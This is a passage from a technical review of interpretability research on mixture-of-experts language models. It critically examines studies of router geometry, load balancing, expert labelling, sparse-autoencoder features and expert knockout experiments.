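They then took 16 stretches of web text and compared every pair of tokens in the middle layer of five pretrained models. Plotting the distance between scores against the distance between hidden states gives a triangle. Pairs with similar hidden states all have similar scores, but pairs with very different hidden states can have similar or very different scores.

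Much the same is true of whole passages. Among 100 web texts and 100 mathematical texts, pairs with more similar average hidden states used more similar experts. Pairs of one web text and one mathematical text had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection, which explains how some experts can come to favour mathematics.

### Necessary and sufficient

The abstract describes similarity of hidden states as "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar use of experts. The triangle contradicts "necessary", because many pairs with different hidden states have similar scores. Wang and colleagues make the same point when they discuss the plots.

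OLMoE's hidden states have 2,048 dimensions and each layer has 64 router vectors, so a hidden state can change in at least 1,984 independent directions without changing any router score.

"Sufficient" is more accurate, but small changes in the hidden state can matter near the cutoff. If the eighth and ninth highest scores are 0.51 and 0.50, a tiny change can replace one expert with the other. Wang and colleagues tested this by keeping only the 1,200 strongest directions of the hidden states. The top expert usually stayed the same, but the expert in sixth place changed for more than 40% of tokens. In some of these cases, two experts may only have swapped ranks, and both still ran.

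The hidden states also don't determine the routing on their own, because it depends on the router vectors too. Suppose the first coordinate of the hidden state records the topic and the second records the part of speech. Router vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) divide the tokens by topic, while (0, 1) and (0, −1) divide them by part of speech. The distances between hidden states are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference in routing.

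### The part of the hidden state that affects routing

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) splits a hidden state into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that doesn't. The router-visible part is the hidden state's projection onto the space spanned by the router vectors, and the router-blind part is the remainder. With router vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the hidden state (3, 2, 7) splits into (3, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 7). Changing the 7 leaves the scores at 3 and 2, although the chosen expert still processes that coordinate.

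In six models, they trained simple classifiers to predict the top-scoring expert from each part. The table gives approximate accuracies as percentages.

| Predicted from | Top expert in the same layer | Top expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | 99 | 35 |
| Blind part | 67 | 65–75 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the visible part contains almost no information about the next layer's choice. However, 35% is far above the 1% to 3% expected by chance if 32 to 128 experts are chosen equally often. They interpret the figures as evidence of a hand-off, in which each layer's experts turn blind content into the signal that controls the next layer's routing.

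The sizes of the two parts could explain much of the pattern. In OLMoE the blind part has about thirty times as many dimensions as the visible part, so it would usually predict any property better. The same problem affects their finding that language, token identity and position are easier to read from the blind part. They don't report a comparison with random subspaces of the same size.

Their clustering results are harder to explain by size. They clustered the hidden states of gpt-oss-20b across nine middle layers, then counted the distinct tokens in samples of ten from each cluster. The average was 4.3 for the visible part, 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the whole hidden state. A random projection to the same number of dimensions would roughly preserve distances, so it would probably give about 1.4. The visible part's clusters therefore contain more varied tokens, but they aren't clearly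 easier to interpret, since at least 95% of clusters passed an automated interpretability check in all three cases.

Ye and colleagues also followed each token's top expert from layer to layer. "Overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning took identical paths through the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. In Qwen3, colons took visibly different paths in type annotations, in clock times and before lists. Ye and colleagues therefore suggest interpreting paths instead of single experts.

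Adding the same vector to every router vector can change the split. The router vectors (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) make only the first coordinate visible. Adding (0, 5, 0) to both makes the second coordinate visible too, even though it still has no effect on which expert runs. This affects only one dimension, but that dimension could matter if the mean router vector points along a component that all the hidden states share. Subtracting the mean router vector from each router vector would solve the problem.

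### Balancing and shared directions

Wang and colleagues' Proposition 2 concerns the component μ that all tokens' hidden states share. They write each hidden state as μ + ξ, where the ξ terms average to zero, and replace the usual balancing loss with a simpler one, the squared distance between the experts' average probabilities and an even split.

If there are N experts and the scores are small, the softmax probability of expert i is approximately

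1/N + (sᵢ − s̄)/N

where s̄ is the average score. Averaging over tokens removes the ξ terms, so expert i's average probability is above or below 1/N only to the extent that rᵢ·μ is above or below the average for all experts. The loss can therefore approach zero only if μ gives every expert the same score. With two experts, if μ adds 0.2 to one score and nothing to the other, the average probabilities are about 0.55 and 0.45. If it adds 0.2 to both, they are equal.

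μ can thus have no effect on routing even if the router vectors aren't perpendicular to it, because only the differences between them need to be. Adding the same vector to every router vector leaves those differences unchanged, so the proposition passes the invariance test.

Wang and colleagues' supporting measurements don't pass this test. They calculated how much of the router vectors' squared length lies along the strongest direction of the hidden states, without centring the router vectors first. For router vectors (1, 5) and (−1, 5), with μ along the second coordinate, 50 of the total squared length of 52 lies along μ, yet μ has no effect on the routing.

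By this measure, the routers suppress the shared direction in gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which were trained with a balancing loss, but not in Trinity Mini and Moonlight, which were trained without one. Trinity Mini and Moonlight also used a different optimiser, Muon, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss. A difference would still make sense, because adjustable biases can cancel the fixed amount μ adds to each expert's score, so a router with biases needs to suppress μ less.

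### Balancing over small batches

Balancing within single sequences discourages specialisation by topic, and Proposition 2 suggests a geometric reason. In a batch that contains only code, μ is the average hidden state of code, while in the next batch it might be the average for legal text. To balance each batch separately, the router must give all experts equal scores on both averages, so the difference between them can't affect routing. The router would need that difference to send code to particular experts. When the loss covers all domains together, the router only has to give all experts equal scores on the overall average.

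Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, found that common training software balances expert use over very small batches, which developers may not intend. Training divides each batch among many processors, and the software calculates the balancing loss separately for each processor's portion. That portion often contains only a few sequences, usually from one domain. They instead add up the experts' token counts across processors before calculating the loss.

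They trained models of 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters, each of which ran 4 of 64 or 160 routed experts per token. If tokens were spread evenly, each expert would therefore be selected for at most about 6% of them. With narrow balancing, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 15% in any of the three domains plotted. With broad balancing, many experts exceeded 20% on mathematics. Several Chinese domains shared many of their most-used experts, and few of these were among the most-used experts for code.

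Broad balancing also improved predictions. The table gives test perplexity for the smallest model after training on 400 billion tokens.

| Sequences balanced together | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 from halfway | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 after the first tenth | 7.283 |
| 512 throughout | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 from halfway | 7.373 |

Even a tenth of training under narrow balancing had a lasting cost, which fits the earlier evidence that routing takes shape early.

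The improvement could have come from the larger sample giving a more precise estimate of how busy each expert is. To check, Qiu and colleagues calculated the loss from a random sample of the whole batch, no larger than one processor's portion. In a shorter run, this gave a perplexity of 8.041, almost the same as the 8.038 for the whole batch and well below the 8.167 for narrow balancing. The diversity of the tokens therefore matters much more than their number. Balancing by biases instead of a loss showed the same effect, with perplexity falling from 8.521 to 8.080.

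Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out in *RouterInterp* that forcing the router to spread each domain over all the experts also gives every expert pieces of many unrelated domains. Qiu and colleagues suggest that narrow balancing partly explains why Mixtral's experts showed so little preference for topics. Wang and colleagues favour the earlier suggestion that these experts started as copies of a dense model, but both explanations could be right.

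### Sixty authors and three routers

Wang and colleagues' most striking evidence against interpretation comes from 60 reasoning models' solutions to 30 problems from HMMT, a student mathematics competition. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the assignments. The overlap between two solutions is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For example, two sets of 20 experts that share 15 have an overlap of 15/25, or 60%.

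Solutions overlapped by about 60% both when different models solved the same problem and when the same model solved different problems. Repeated solutions to the same problem by the same model overlapped considerably more.

Wang and colleagues average their results over three mixture-of-experts models, which they call the evaluated models. These three presumably read all the solutions as text, without using the routers of the 60 models that wrote them (where those models had routers). The abstract describes the first figure as the overlap "between different models answering the same question", which sounds like a comparison between one model's experts and another's, but that comparison would be meaningless because expert numbers are arbitrary.

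On that reading, changing which model wrote a solution affects a router about as much as changing the problem. The routing can still be interpretable, because models differ in ways a person can recognise, such as how they format equations, how often they check their work and how long their solutions are.

The 60% figure is also hard to judge without knowing the size of the sets. Two random sets would overlap by about 60% if each contained three-quarters of the experts, and by about 33% if each contained half.

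Counting experts over a whole solution could also hide routing that depends on the problem. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) compares the experts used to produce one fixed token at the end of different responses. The choice of experts still varied with the type of task and the particular problem. In gpt-oss, routing at a fixed marker before the final answer also separated the low, medium and high reasoning-effort settings, with less than 1% contamination between them.

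### Prompts and deep layers

In another test, Wang and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned model Ling-mini pairs of related requests, such as explaining a concept in plain or in mathematical language. Expert use was almost identical while the model processed the prompts, which isn't surprising because the prompts in each pair differed in only a few words. Once the model began generating answers, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others. Counts of expert use on prompts alone can therefore be a poor guide to which experts a model will use in its answers.

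In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, two unrelated prompts, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, were routed to nearly the same experts. Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing those that ran most often on a single handwritten paragraph. The loss on prompts from four topics rose by less than 10%. It rose much more when the text included the model's answers, so the deleted experts still mattered.

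Wang and colleagues suggest that the last layers prepare for the start of the answer, which is nearly the same for every prompt in gpt-oss. Removing the chat template, the standard text that marks the turns of a conversation, reduced the similarity. They didn't find comparable behaviour in ERNIE-4.5, which isn't a reasoning model. In the other models, unrelated prompts used nearly the same experts only after the researchers repeated each input several times. The abstract's claim that this happens "especially in reasoning models" therefore rests mainly on one model.

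The effect of depth on expert specialisation seems to differ between models. *DBES* (2026), a benchmark for expert specialisation, reports that DeepSeek uses similar experts for different domains in its early layers and increasingly different ones in deeper layers. In Qwen, expert use becomes similar again across domains in the last layer, except for medicine, which has its own experts from the first layer.

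### The standing committee

A separate team had argued in January, in *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), that a few experts dominate in every domain. They divided the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, into nine domains and ran the questions through OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's weights at the last token of each question and ranked the experts.

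To be considered for the "standing committee", an expert had to rank among the top k in at least eight of the nine domains, where k is the number of experts the model runs per token. The committee consisted of the candidates that best combined a high average rank with little variation between domains. Committees had one to five members. The sets of top experts for different domains overlapped by about 87% on average in all three models.

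The full tables show the committee receiving a majority of the routing weight in only 15 of 90 layers, although the abstract says it does so consistently. Ten of those 15 layers are in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and none are in OLMoE. The highest share is 70.5%, for four of the 64 experts in one DeepSeek layer.

Such concentration can hardly be typical of ordinary text, where load balancing would normally give four of 64 experts around 6% of assignments. It probably arises because the study covered only the last token. If every question ended with the same cue for an answer, as prompts for this test often do, the router would process nearly the same words in every domain.

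The paper also reports high Gini coefficients, a measure of inequality between 0 and 1, as separate evidence of concentration. If a model used the same k of its N experts equally for every question, the coefficient would be 1 − k/N, which is 0.875 for OLMoE and 0.938 for Qwen. The reported averages are only slightly higher, at 0.896 and 0.947, so they add little to the finding that the top experts overlap between domains.

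In a further test on multilingual web text, DeepSeek-V2-Lite also had small committees, but they often contained different experts. The two committees share no experts in 6 of the 14 layers reported for both kinds of text. Which experts are in the committee therefore depends on the text, even if a small group dominates each time.

Masking the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 19%, depending on the layer. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with masking other experts. In the layer with the lowest result, the model still answered 62% of the questions but got fewer than 5% of those right, when guessing among four options would give 25%. Lost knowledge alone can't explain a score below chance, so there may have been a problem with the format or scoring of the answers.

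### Measures that survive reparameterisation

These studies use several measures of similarity, some of which can change even when the function the model computes stays the same. The table shows which measures change after rotating the hidden states or adding the same vector to every router vector, assuming softmax weights.

| Measure | Rotation | Common shift |
|---|---|---|
| Distance or cosine between hidden states | Same | Same |
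| Distance or cosine between raw scores | Same | Changes |
| Distance between scores after subtracting each token's average | Same | Same |
| Share of raw router vectors along a shared direction | Same | Changes |
| Size of the visible and blind parts | Same | Changes |
| Expert frequencies, overlaps and softmax weights | Same | Same |
| Prediction of the expert from the largest coordinates | Changes | Same |

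The last row refers to another result from Ye and colleagues, who predicted the top expert with roughly 30% to 80% accuracy using only the 2% of coordinates with the largest average size. Random coordinates gave an accuracy of a few per cent. A rotation could spread the same information over all the coordinates. Repeating the test with the strongest directions of variation would avoid this dependence on the coordinate system.

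Distances between hidden states have a different weakness because they depend on each coordinate's scale factor. Expert frequencies and overlaps are the safest measures in the table, as long as both texts pass through the same model.

### Roles that geometry explains

Suppose the hidden states of French text lie close together and the router sends most of them to one expert. The geometry explains why the expert receives French, but this explanation isn't evidence against the expert having a specialised role. An objection to that role has to be that the groups of tokens don't match human categories or that the experts do nothing distinctive with them.

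Hidden states reflect meaning as well as wording. Wang and colleagues found that "apple" in everyday text and in code used many of the same experts in the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, but fewer in later layers. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that the experts for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" overlapped by only 14% at each of the first two "hops" of the token's path through the experts and by 33% at the third. It describes the routing as "genuinely semantic", but one word in two phrases is weak evidence for such a general claim, especially as the neighbouring words differ too.

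Wang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect routing to follow human categories unless training explicitly encourages it. They cite *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026), in which an added objective made experts concentrate on single domains, while ordinary experts handled a mixture. But Qiu and colleagues obtained clear domain preferences just by relaxing the balancing constraint, without rewarding the model for separating domains.

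Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by what they contain or by the transformation they require. If experts group them by transformation, an expert could have a coherent function even though its tokens look unrelated to a person.

Individual neurons inside the experts give some evidence that computation does depend on the domain. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* ranks neurons by the size of their contribution to the layer's output. The score is a neuron's activation multiplied by the length of its outgoing weight vector, so scaling one up and the other down by the same factor doesn't change the score. Across six models, the top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58% to 74% between two samples from the same domain, and by 15% to 24% between samples from different domains.

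Most of this gap remained when the comparison included only token types that occurred in every domain, so vocabulary differences can't explain all of it. Routing contributes to the gap because neurons in experts that don't run score zero. But samples from the same domain still overlapped more than samples from different domains after an adjustment for how many tokens each expert received.

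## Two descriptions of the experts in OLMoE

In 2026, two teams used language models to describe what each expert in OLMoE does. Herbst, Wermter and Lee's *The Expert Strikes Back* concluded that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Lasy and colleagues concluded that each expert serves a collection of unrelated features. One expert they describe responds to C preprocessor directives and also to herbs and spices.

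Both teams reject the idea that an expert covers one broad subject such as biology, but they disagree about whether a single short description can fit an expert.

### Labels from the strongest outputs

A router can select an expert that then adds almost nothing to the hidden state. Herbst and colleagues therefore ranked text by the size of each expert's contribution, which for a token with hidden state h is

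vᵢ |Eᵢ(h)|

where vᵢ is the router's weight for expert i and |Eᵢ(h)| is the length of the expert's output vector. They took 2 million tokens from the Pile in sequences of 32, and scored each sequence by its single largest contribution. For every expert they kept the top 40 sequences.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a language model, received 20 of the expert's top 40 sequences, along with the next tokens that the expert's output favoured most where the expert was most strongly active, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. It then received the label with 20 new sequences, 10 from the expert's top 40 and 10 from other experts in the layer, and classified each as fitting the label or not. The resulting F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted sequences that belong to the expert) and recall (the share of the expert's sequences that were accepted).

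In the eight OLMoE layers tested, most experts scored above 0.8. Expert 17 in layer 15, labelled "Closes LaTeX mathematical environments by predicting closing braces and formatting markers", scored 1.0. Expert 59 in layer 14, whose label concerns the rules of role-playing games, scored 0.82.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because accepting all 20 sequences would already give 0.67. A label can also score well without distinguishing its expert from the others. One that fits all ten of its expert's sequences and three of the other ten scores 0.87. About a third of the labels for layer 1 begin with "Mid-word", and many of those also mention proper nouns and technical terms.

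A high score doesn't guarantee the right description either. Expert 60 in layer 9 is labelled "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", with a score of 0.88, but it also responds strongly to the "uru" in "GuruFocus", a financial website. After studying the expert more closely, Herbst and colleagues concluded that it detects letter patterns that happen to be common in such names.

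The labels also describe very little of what an expert processes. If the load is balanced, each OLMoE expert receives about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, and the 40 peaks that determine its label are one in 6,250 of the tokens it receives. Herbst and colleagues call expert 59 "dedicated to RPG content", but most of its tokens can hardly be about role-playing games. If such content made up 0.1% of the text and expert 59 received all of it, it would still be less than 1% of the expert's tokens.

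### Triggers and targets

To check that the labels describe how the experts affect the model's predictions, Herbst and colleagues picked ten experts at random from each of three OLMoE layers. Gemini wrote 20 test cases for each expert from the expert's label alone. Each case has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word that the expert should make more likely. In "the elephant in the room", for example, "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target.

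They then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each one's output directly raised the target's score. In most cases, the expert with the matching label came first or at least in the top eight. Only eight experts run, so any expert that runs and raises the score at all is in the top eight. The result mainly shows that the router chose the expert where the label predicted. This is still good evidence, because a randomly chosen expert would run only 12.5% of the time.

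Herbst and colleagues also tested each expert on control prompts written for other experts in the same layer, and report that the router did not select the expert in 80% of cases. But a token skips any given expert 87.5% of the time on average, so the experts ran on control prompts slightly more often than chance would predict. The labels predict where an expert will run, but the controls provide no evidence that it runs less often than chance on other text.

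Herbst and colleagues describe this as a causal test, but it measures only an expert's direct effect on the final scores. Removing the expert would also measure its indirect effect through later layers.

### One neuron per concept

Herbst and colleagues expected experts to have simple descriptions because of an earlier result about neurons. They tested 58 concepts, such as "verb", "superscript" and "function call", in 12 models. For each concept they trained sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that use only 1 to 64 of a component's neurons. In the mixture-of-experts models, a probe on one neuron often did nearly as well as a probe on 64. Single-neuron probes did much worse in ordinary transformers. OLMoE did better than OLMo-7B, an ordinary model from the same family that uses about seven times as many parameters per token.

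Part of this advantage may come from the method, which selects the best component anywhere in the model for each concept. OLMoE has 1,024 experts with 1,024 neurons each, or about 1.05 million neurons, whereas OLMo-7B has about 350,000. A search through three times as many candidates is more likely to find a good one.

They also tested each expert only on the tokens it received. Each concept started with equal numbers of positive and negative tokens, but the router can upset that balance, and they don't mention restoring it. If 450 of the 500 sampled tokens an expert received were verbs, a probe that labelled every token a verb would have an F1 score of about 0.95 without using any neuron. Sparser routing could make such lopsided samples more common, which might help explain why the sparser models scored higher.

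Even if the neurons are as specialised as they seem, the experts may not be. An expert with 1,024 single-purpose neurons could perform 1,024 unrelated tasks. Herbst and colleagues argue that the router prevents this by sending each expert a coherent family of inputs, but the two studies disagree about whether each expert's inputs form such a family.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows, in toy models with ten experts each, that an expert can represent a feature separately from all others and still often not run on inputs that contain it. Of 1,000 experts, 539 represented at least one feature this way. An expert with exactly one such feature ran 67% of the time when that feature occurred alone, but only 18% of the time when it occurred with others. The average expert ran about 10% of the time.

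### Coarse and fine clusters

Herbst and colleagues also measured specialisation without using labels. They sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar tokens, then recorded how often each expert received tokens from each cluster and how often its output favoured them. They compared both distributions with the layer's average using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The table gives the scores for the three experts above.

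| Expert | Received, 10 clusters | Received, 5,000 clusters | Favoured, 10 clusters | Favoured, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Role-playing games | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Letter patterns in names | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The first two experts receive a fairly ordinary mixture of tokens but favour an unusual set of next tokens. They are a good example of functional specialisation without much routing specialisation, at least by token identity.

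In the late layers generally, the scores for favoured tokens were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as strong evidence that experts perform narrow tasks. However, splitting clusters into smaller ones can never lower the divergence, and it will usually raise it. (Their coarse and fine clusters aren't exactly nested, but the same tendency applies.)

An expert with several unrelated tasks would produce the same pattern. For example, a vocabulary might have two broad clusters, symbols and animals, each split into two equal narrow clusters. Brackets are one of the symbol clusters, and bees are one of the animal clusters. If the layer favours all four narrow clusters equally, an expert that favours only brackets and bees, in equal amounts, has a divergence of 0 for the broad clusters and 0.31 for the narrow ones. Low scores for broad clusters and high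 scores for narrow ones therefore rule out an expert for a single broad subject, but they don't show whether the expert has one narrow task or many.

### Twenty features and eleven clusters

Lasy and colleagues state the disagreement as two hypotheses. Text contains far more fine-grained topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many of them. The domain specialisation hypothesis is that the topics and constructions an expert handles are similar and form a coherent domain, while the superposed specialisation hypothesis is that they are mostly unrelated.

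Two arguments support the second hypothesis. The first is that topics that often occur together would interfere with each other if they used the same neurons, whereas herbs and preprocessor directives rarely occur together, so one expert can process both with little interference. The second is that load balancing over small batches spreads each domain across all the experts, as described in the previous section.

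To find the topics, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ z_f d_f

Here b is a constant vector, d_f is the direction of feature f, and z_f is its strength, which is zero for most features. The OLMoE autoencoders have 32,768 features, of which 32 are active for each token.

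The next step was to work out which features lead the router to choose each expert. For expert i, Lasy and colleagues define the routing margin as

mᵢ = sᵢ − (the kth highest score among the other experts)

The margin is positive exactly when the expert runs. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 and k = 2, the second expert has a margin of 0.5 and the third −0.5. They estimated how much each active feature raises the margin, and gave a feature credit for an expert if it raised the margin more on tokens the expert received than on other tokens. They then assigned each feature to at most one expert, the one for which it had the most credit.

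A language model described every feature in words, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's top 20 features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. For comparison, the number would be 1 for an expert with a single domain, and about 16.6 if the features were random and the clusters equally large.

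These averages are hard to reconcile with one coherent domain per expert, but both comparison values are questionable. A medical expert could have features for anatomy, drugs and surgery. These might well fall into different clusters, so an expert with one coherent domain could score above 1. The value for random features is questionable because clusters are rarely equal in size. If five of the 50 clusters held 65% of the features, 20 random features would fall into about 11 clusters on average, the same as for the real experts. Counting clusters after shuffling the features between experts would give a proper baseline.

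Assigning each feature to only one expert probably also raises the count. OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so eight experts might share a dozen LaTeX features. The rule would divide those features among them, and weaker features from elsewhere would fill the rest of each expert's list.

Lasy and colleagues also found that routing is easier to predict from many features than from a few. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, the F1 score for predicting whether an expert runs rose from 0.28 with one active feature per token to 0.79 with 128. They consider this consistent with experts that serve unrelated features. I don't think the result helps decide between the hypotheses, since an expert for medicine would need many features too.

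### Scoring the explanations

Finally, Lasy and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each expert based on its top 45 features. For each feature, they gave the model passages where the feature was active, including some where the expert ran and some where it didn't. A second model then used the explanation to pick out the expert's 15 passages from a set of 100. In a small check on 150 passages, this second model agreed with human judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other.

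They scored several other methods on the same test, including that of Herbst and colleagues. The table gives the average F1 scores.

| Explanation based on | OLMoE | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Top 45 features | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Strongest outputs, as in Herbst and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| The 100 tokens that most often go to the expert | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The feature-based explanations are clearly better than the alternatives, but they still lead to many mistakes. On gpt-oss-20b, fewer than half of the passages selected using them belonged to the expert. They are also much longer than 12 words, and longer explanations with more features tended to score higher.

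Labels based on strongest outputs scored above 0.8 for most OLMoE experts in one study but averaged 0.31 in the other. The studies used different proportions of positive and negative passages, which explains some of the gap. A label that accepts 90% of an expert's passages and 20% of all others would score 0.86 with equal numbers of each, but 0.59 with 15 positives and 85 negatives. The rest of the gap must come from other changes, including a stricter scoring prompt and, probably most importantly, a different choice of positive passages.

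### An expert that fits both descriptions

Herbst and colleagues tested their labels on an expert's strongest outputs, whereas Lasy and colleagues tested theirs on passages where the expert ran, however weak its output. To see how much this difference can matter, suppose an expert receives 250,000 tokens of the following kinds.

| Context | Tokens | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | 10,000 | 8 |
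| Herbs and spices | 80,000 | 1 |
| Injuries | 80,000 | 1 |
| Electronic components | 80,000 | 1 |

The expert's 40 strongest sequences all contain LaTeX, so a model that reads them will label the expert "closes LaTeX brackets". The label gets a perfect score on the other strong sequences. It also passes the trigger test, because the expert runs on LaTeX and favours closing brackets.

The features that predict when this expert runs fall into at least four unrelated clusters, so the expert also supports the superposed hypothesis. If we draw 15 of its tokens at random, there is a 54% chance that none is LaTeX, and the previously perfect label then scores zero. In the real comparison on OLMoE, 19% of the labels made from the strongest outputs scored exactly zero.

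One of the failures that Herbst and colleagues report looks like a real case of this kind. A model labelled expert 5 in layer 11 as completing common abbreviations, because 11 of the 20 sequences contained "i.e.". The others included the starts of "Answers", "jungle" and "Nissen", as well as file paths and web addresses. Herbst and colleagues attribute the failure to the labelling model ignoring these examples, but a label of 12 words could hardly have covered them all.

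The instructions to the models also favoured opposite kinds of description. Herbst and colleagues asked for a single hypothesis about what the examples had in common, while Lasy and colleagues supplied examples already grouped by feature and asked for distinct patterns to be kept separate. The short labels are therefore weak evidence that experts have one task, and the unrelated topics often listed in Lasy and colleagues' explanations are weak evidence for the superposed hypothesis.

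The measurements in the two studies seem compatible to me, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger reading of the labels, on which expert 17 only closes brackets. Neither team scored the same label separately on an expert's strong, typical and weak outputs, which would show how much of the expert's behaviour the label describes.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) connects the two approaches by applying a sparse autoencoder to a layer's output. Because that output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, and the autoencoder computes each feature's strength linearly before discarding weak features, one can calculate exactly how much each expert contributes to each feature. In three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, most features had only one or two dominant experts, and contributions were much more concentrated than router weights. A feature can thus depend mainly on one expert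 while that expert also dominates many other features, as we would expect if both studies are right.

### Labels, output sizes and neurons under reparameterisation

The label for expert 17 describes what the expert does, so it remains true if we renumber the experts and move the label with the expert. In OLMoE, neither a rotation nor a common shift changes the contributions used to rank the sequences. But ERNIE-4.5, which Herbst and colleagues also labelled, has shared experts. Moving computation between these and the routed experts, where possible, could change which sequences rank highest.

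The sparse probes are less robust to rescaling. They use the neurons whose average activation differs most between tokens with and without the concept. Rescaling a neuron by a factor of 10 through its second input projection multiplies this difference by 10 but leaves the expert's function unchanged, so the probe may select that neuron over a better one. Dividing each difference by the neuron's standard deviation would solve this. Rescaling doesn't affect how well a neuron separates tokens with the concept from those without it, so the claim that a single neuron detects superscripts still holds.

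The ranking in the trigger test has a similar problem, caused by a common shift of the token vectors in the model's output layer. If an expert raises every token's score by 2, the prediction doesn't change, but the expert still gets 2 points for "room" in the test. A common shift can add or remove such points, and so change the experts' ranks. Measuring how much an expert raises the target's score relative to the average token's would avoid this. The shift doesn't affect the lists of favoured tokens, because it changes every token's score equally.

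The routing margin, however, is a difference between two scores, so adding the same vector to every router vector doesn't change it. Lasy and colleagues also tried choosing features by the cosine between a feature's direction and the router vector, which does change under such a shift. Features chosen that way predicted routing less well, especially when there were few of them.

### Features from another seed

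The autoencoder is also trained, so its features could depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seeds and matched features between them with the Hungarian algorithm. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its match was at least 0.7 for both input and output weights. Only 42% of features were shared for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B.

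The autoencoders for OLMoE have the same number of features as those for Pythia. They are TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, and Paulo and Belrose found this type especially dependent on the seed. Longer training made features more stable, but the OLMoE autoencoders were trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Pythia. If 42% of the OLMoE features had a close counterpart in a second run, about 8 of an expert's top 20 would too.

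A feature can have a sensible description and still not recur in another run. In one run, Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 for accuracy, but the closest match in the other run was an unrelated feature with a cosine similarity of only 0.10.

Later results are more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though the criterion for a match was somewhat looser. Most features recurred either almost always or almost never. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing the hidden states and predicting the next token. Unstable features responded more often to particular strings of letters or punctuation.

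The unstable features also spanned nearly the same subspace in every run, although their individual directions differed. For example, two autoencoders can describe the same plane using different pairs of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in synthetic data, where the autoencoders recovered the right subspace but not the features that had generated it. The data can determine what several components represent together but not how to divide it between them, as with surplus experts that share a Voronoi cell.

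The superposed hypothesis requires only that each expert's features be spread over unrelated topics to about the same degree across seeds, which is plausible even if many of the features change. Lasy and colleagues did not repeat their analysis with other seeds. Doing so for OLMoE would take little compute, since training all four autoencoders took about two hours on one graphics processor.

Seed dependence also matters for single-number measures of specialisation. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* introduced a Semantic Specialization Index based on autoencoder features. The index doesn't rise throughout training, and better language models don't always have more specialised experts, which the paper interprets as a sign of an optimal degree of specialisation. To rule out the autoencoder as the source of such differences, one would need to calculate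 the index with several autoencoder seeds at each stage of training and check that the changes exceed the variation between seeds.

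## Removing, swapping and replacing experts

Token counts and labels describe how an expert behaves while the model runs normally. Researchers can get more direct evidence of what an expert does by altering the model and measuring how its predictions change. They have removed experts, swapped them for others and replaced the router. Some developers decide before training what each expert will learn.

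### Removing one expert at a time

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* describes small models trained on the same total amount of text. Some were trained on a large collection once, and others on a small collection many times. After training, the researchers set each expert's weights to zero in turn, leaving the router and the other experts unchanged, and recalculated the loss on 16,384 tokens of web text not used in training. The increase in loss is the expert's knockout cost, and the paper reports the median over all experts. Unlike the trigger-and-target test on OLMoE, this measure includes an expert's effects through later layers.

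The models with 80 million active parameters used four experts per token. When the training text wasn't repeated, knocking out experts harmed performance more in models with fewer experts. Training on the same text 32 times multiplied this harm by 1.1 in a model with 16 experts and by 2.3 in one with 128. In models with 200 million active parameters, dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, reduced the harm at every level of repetition.

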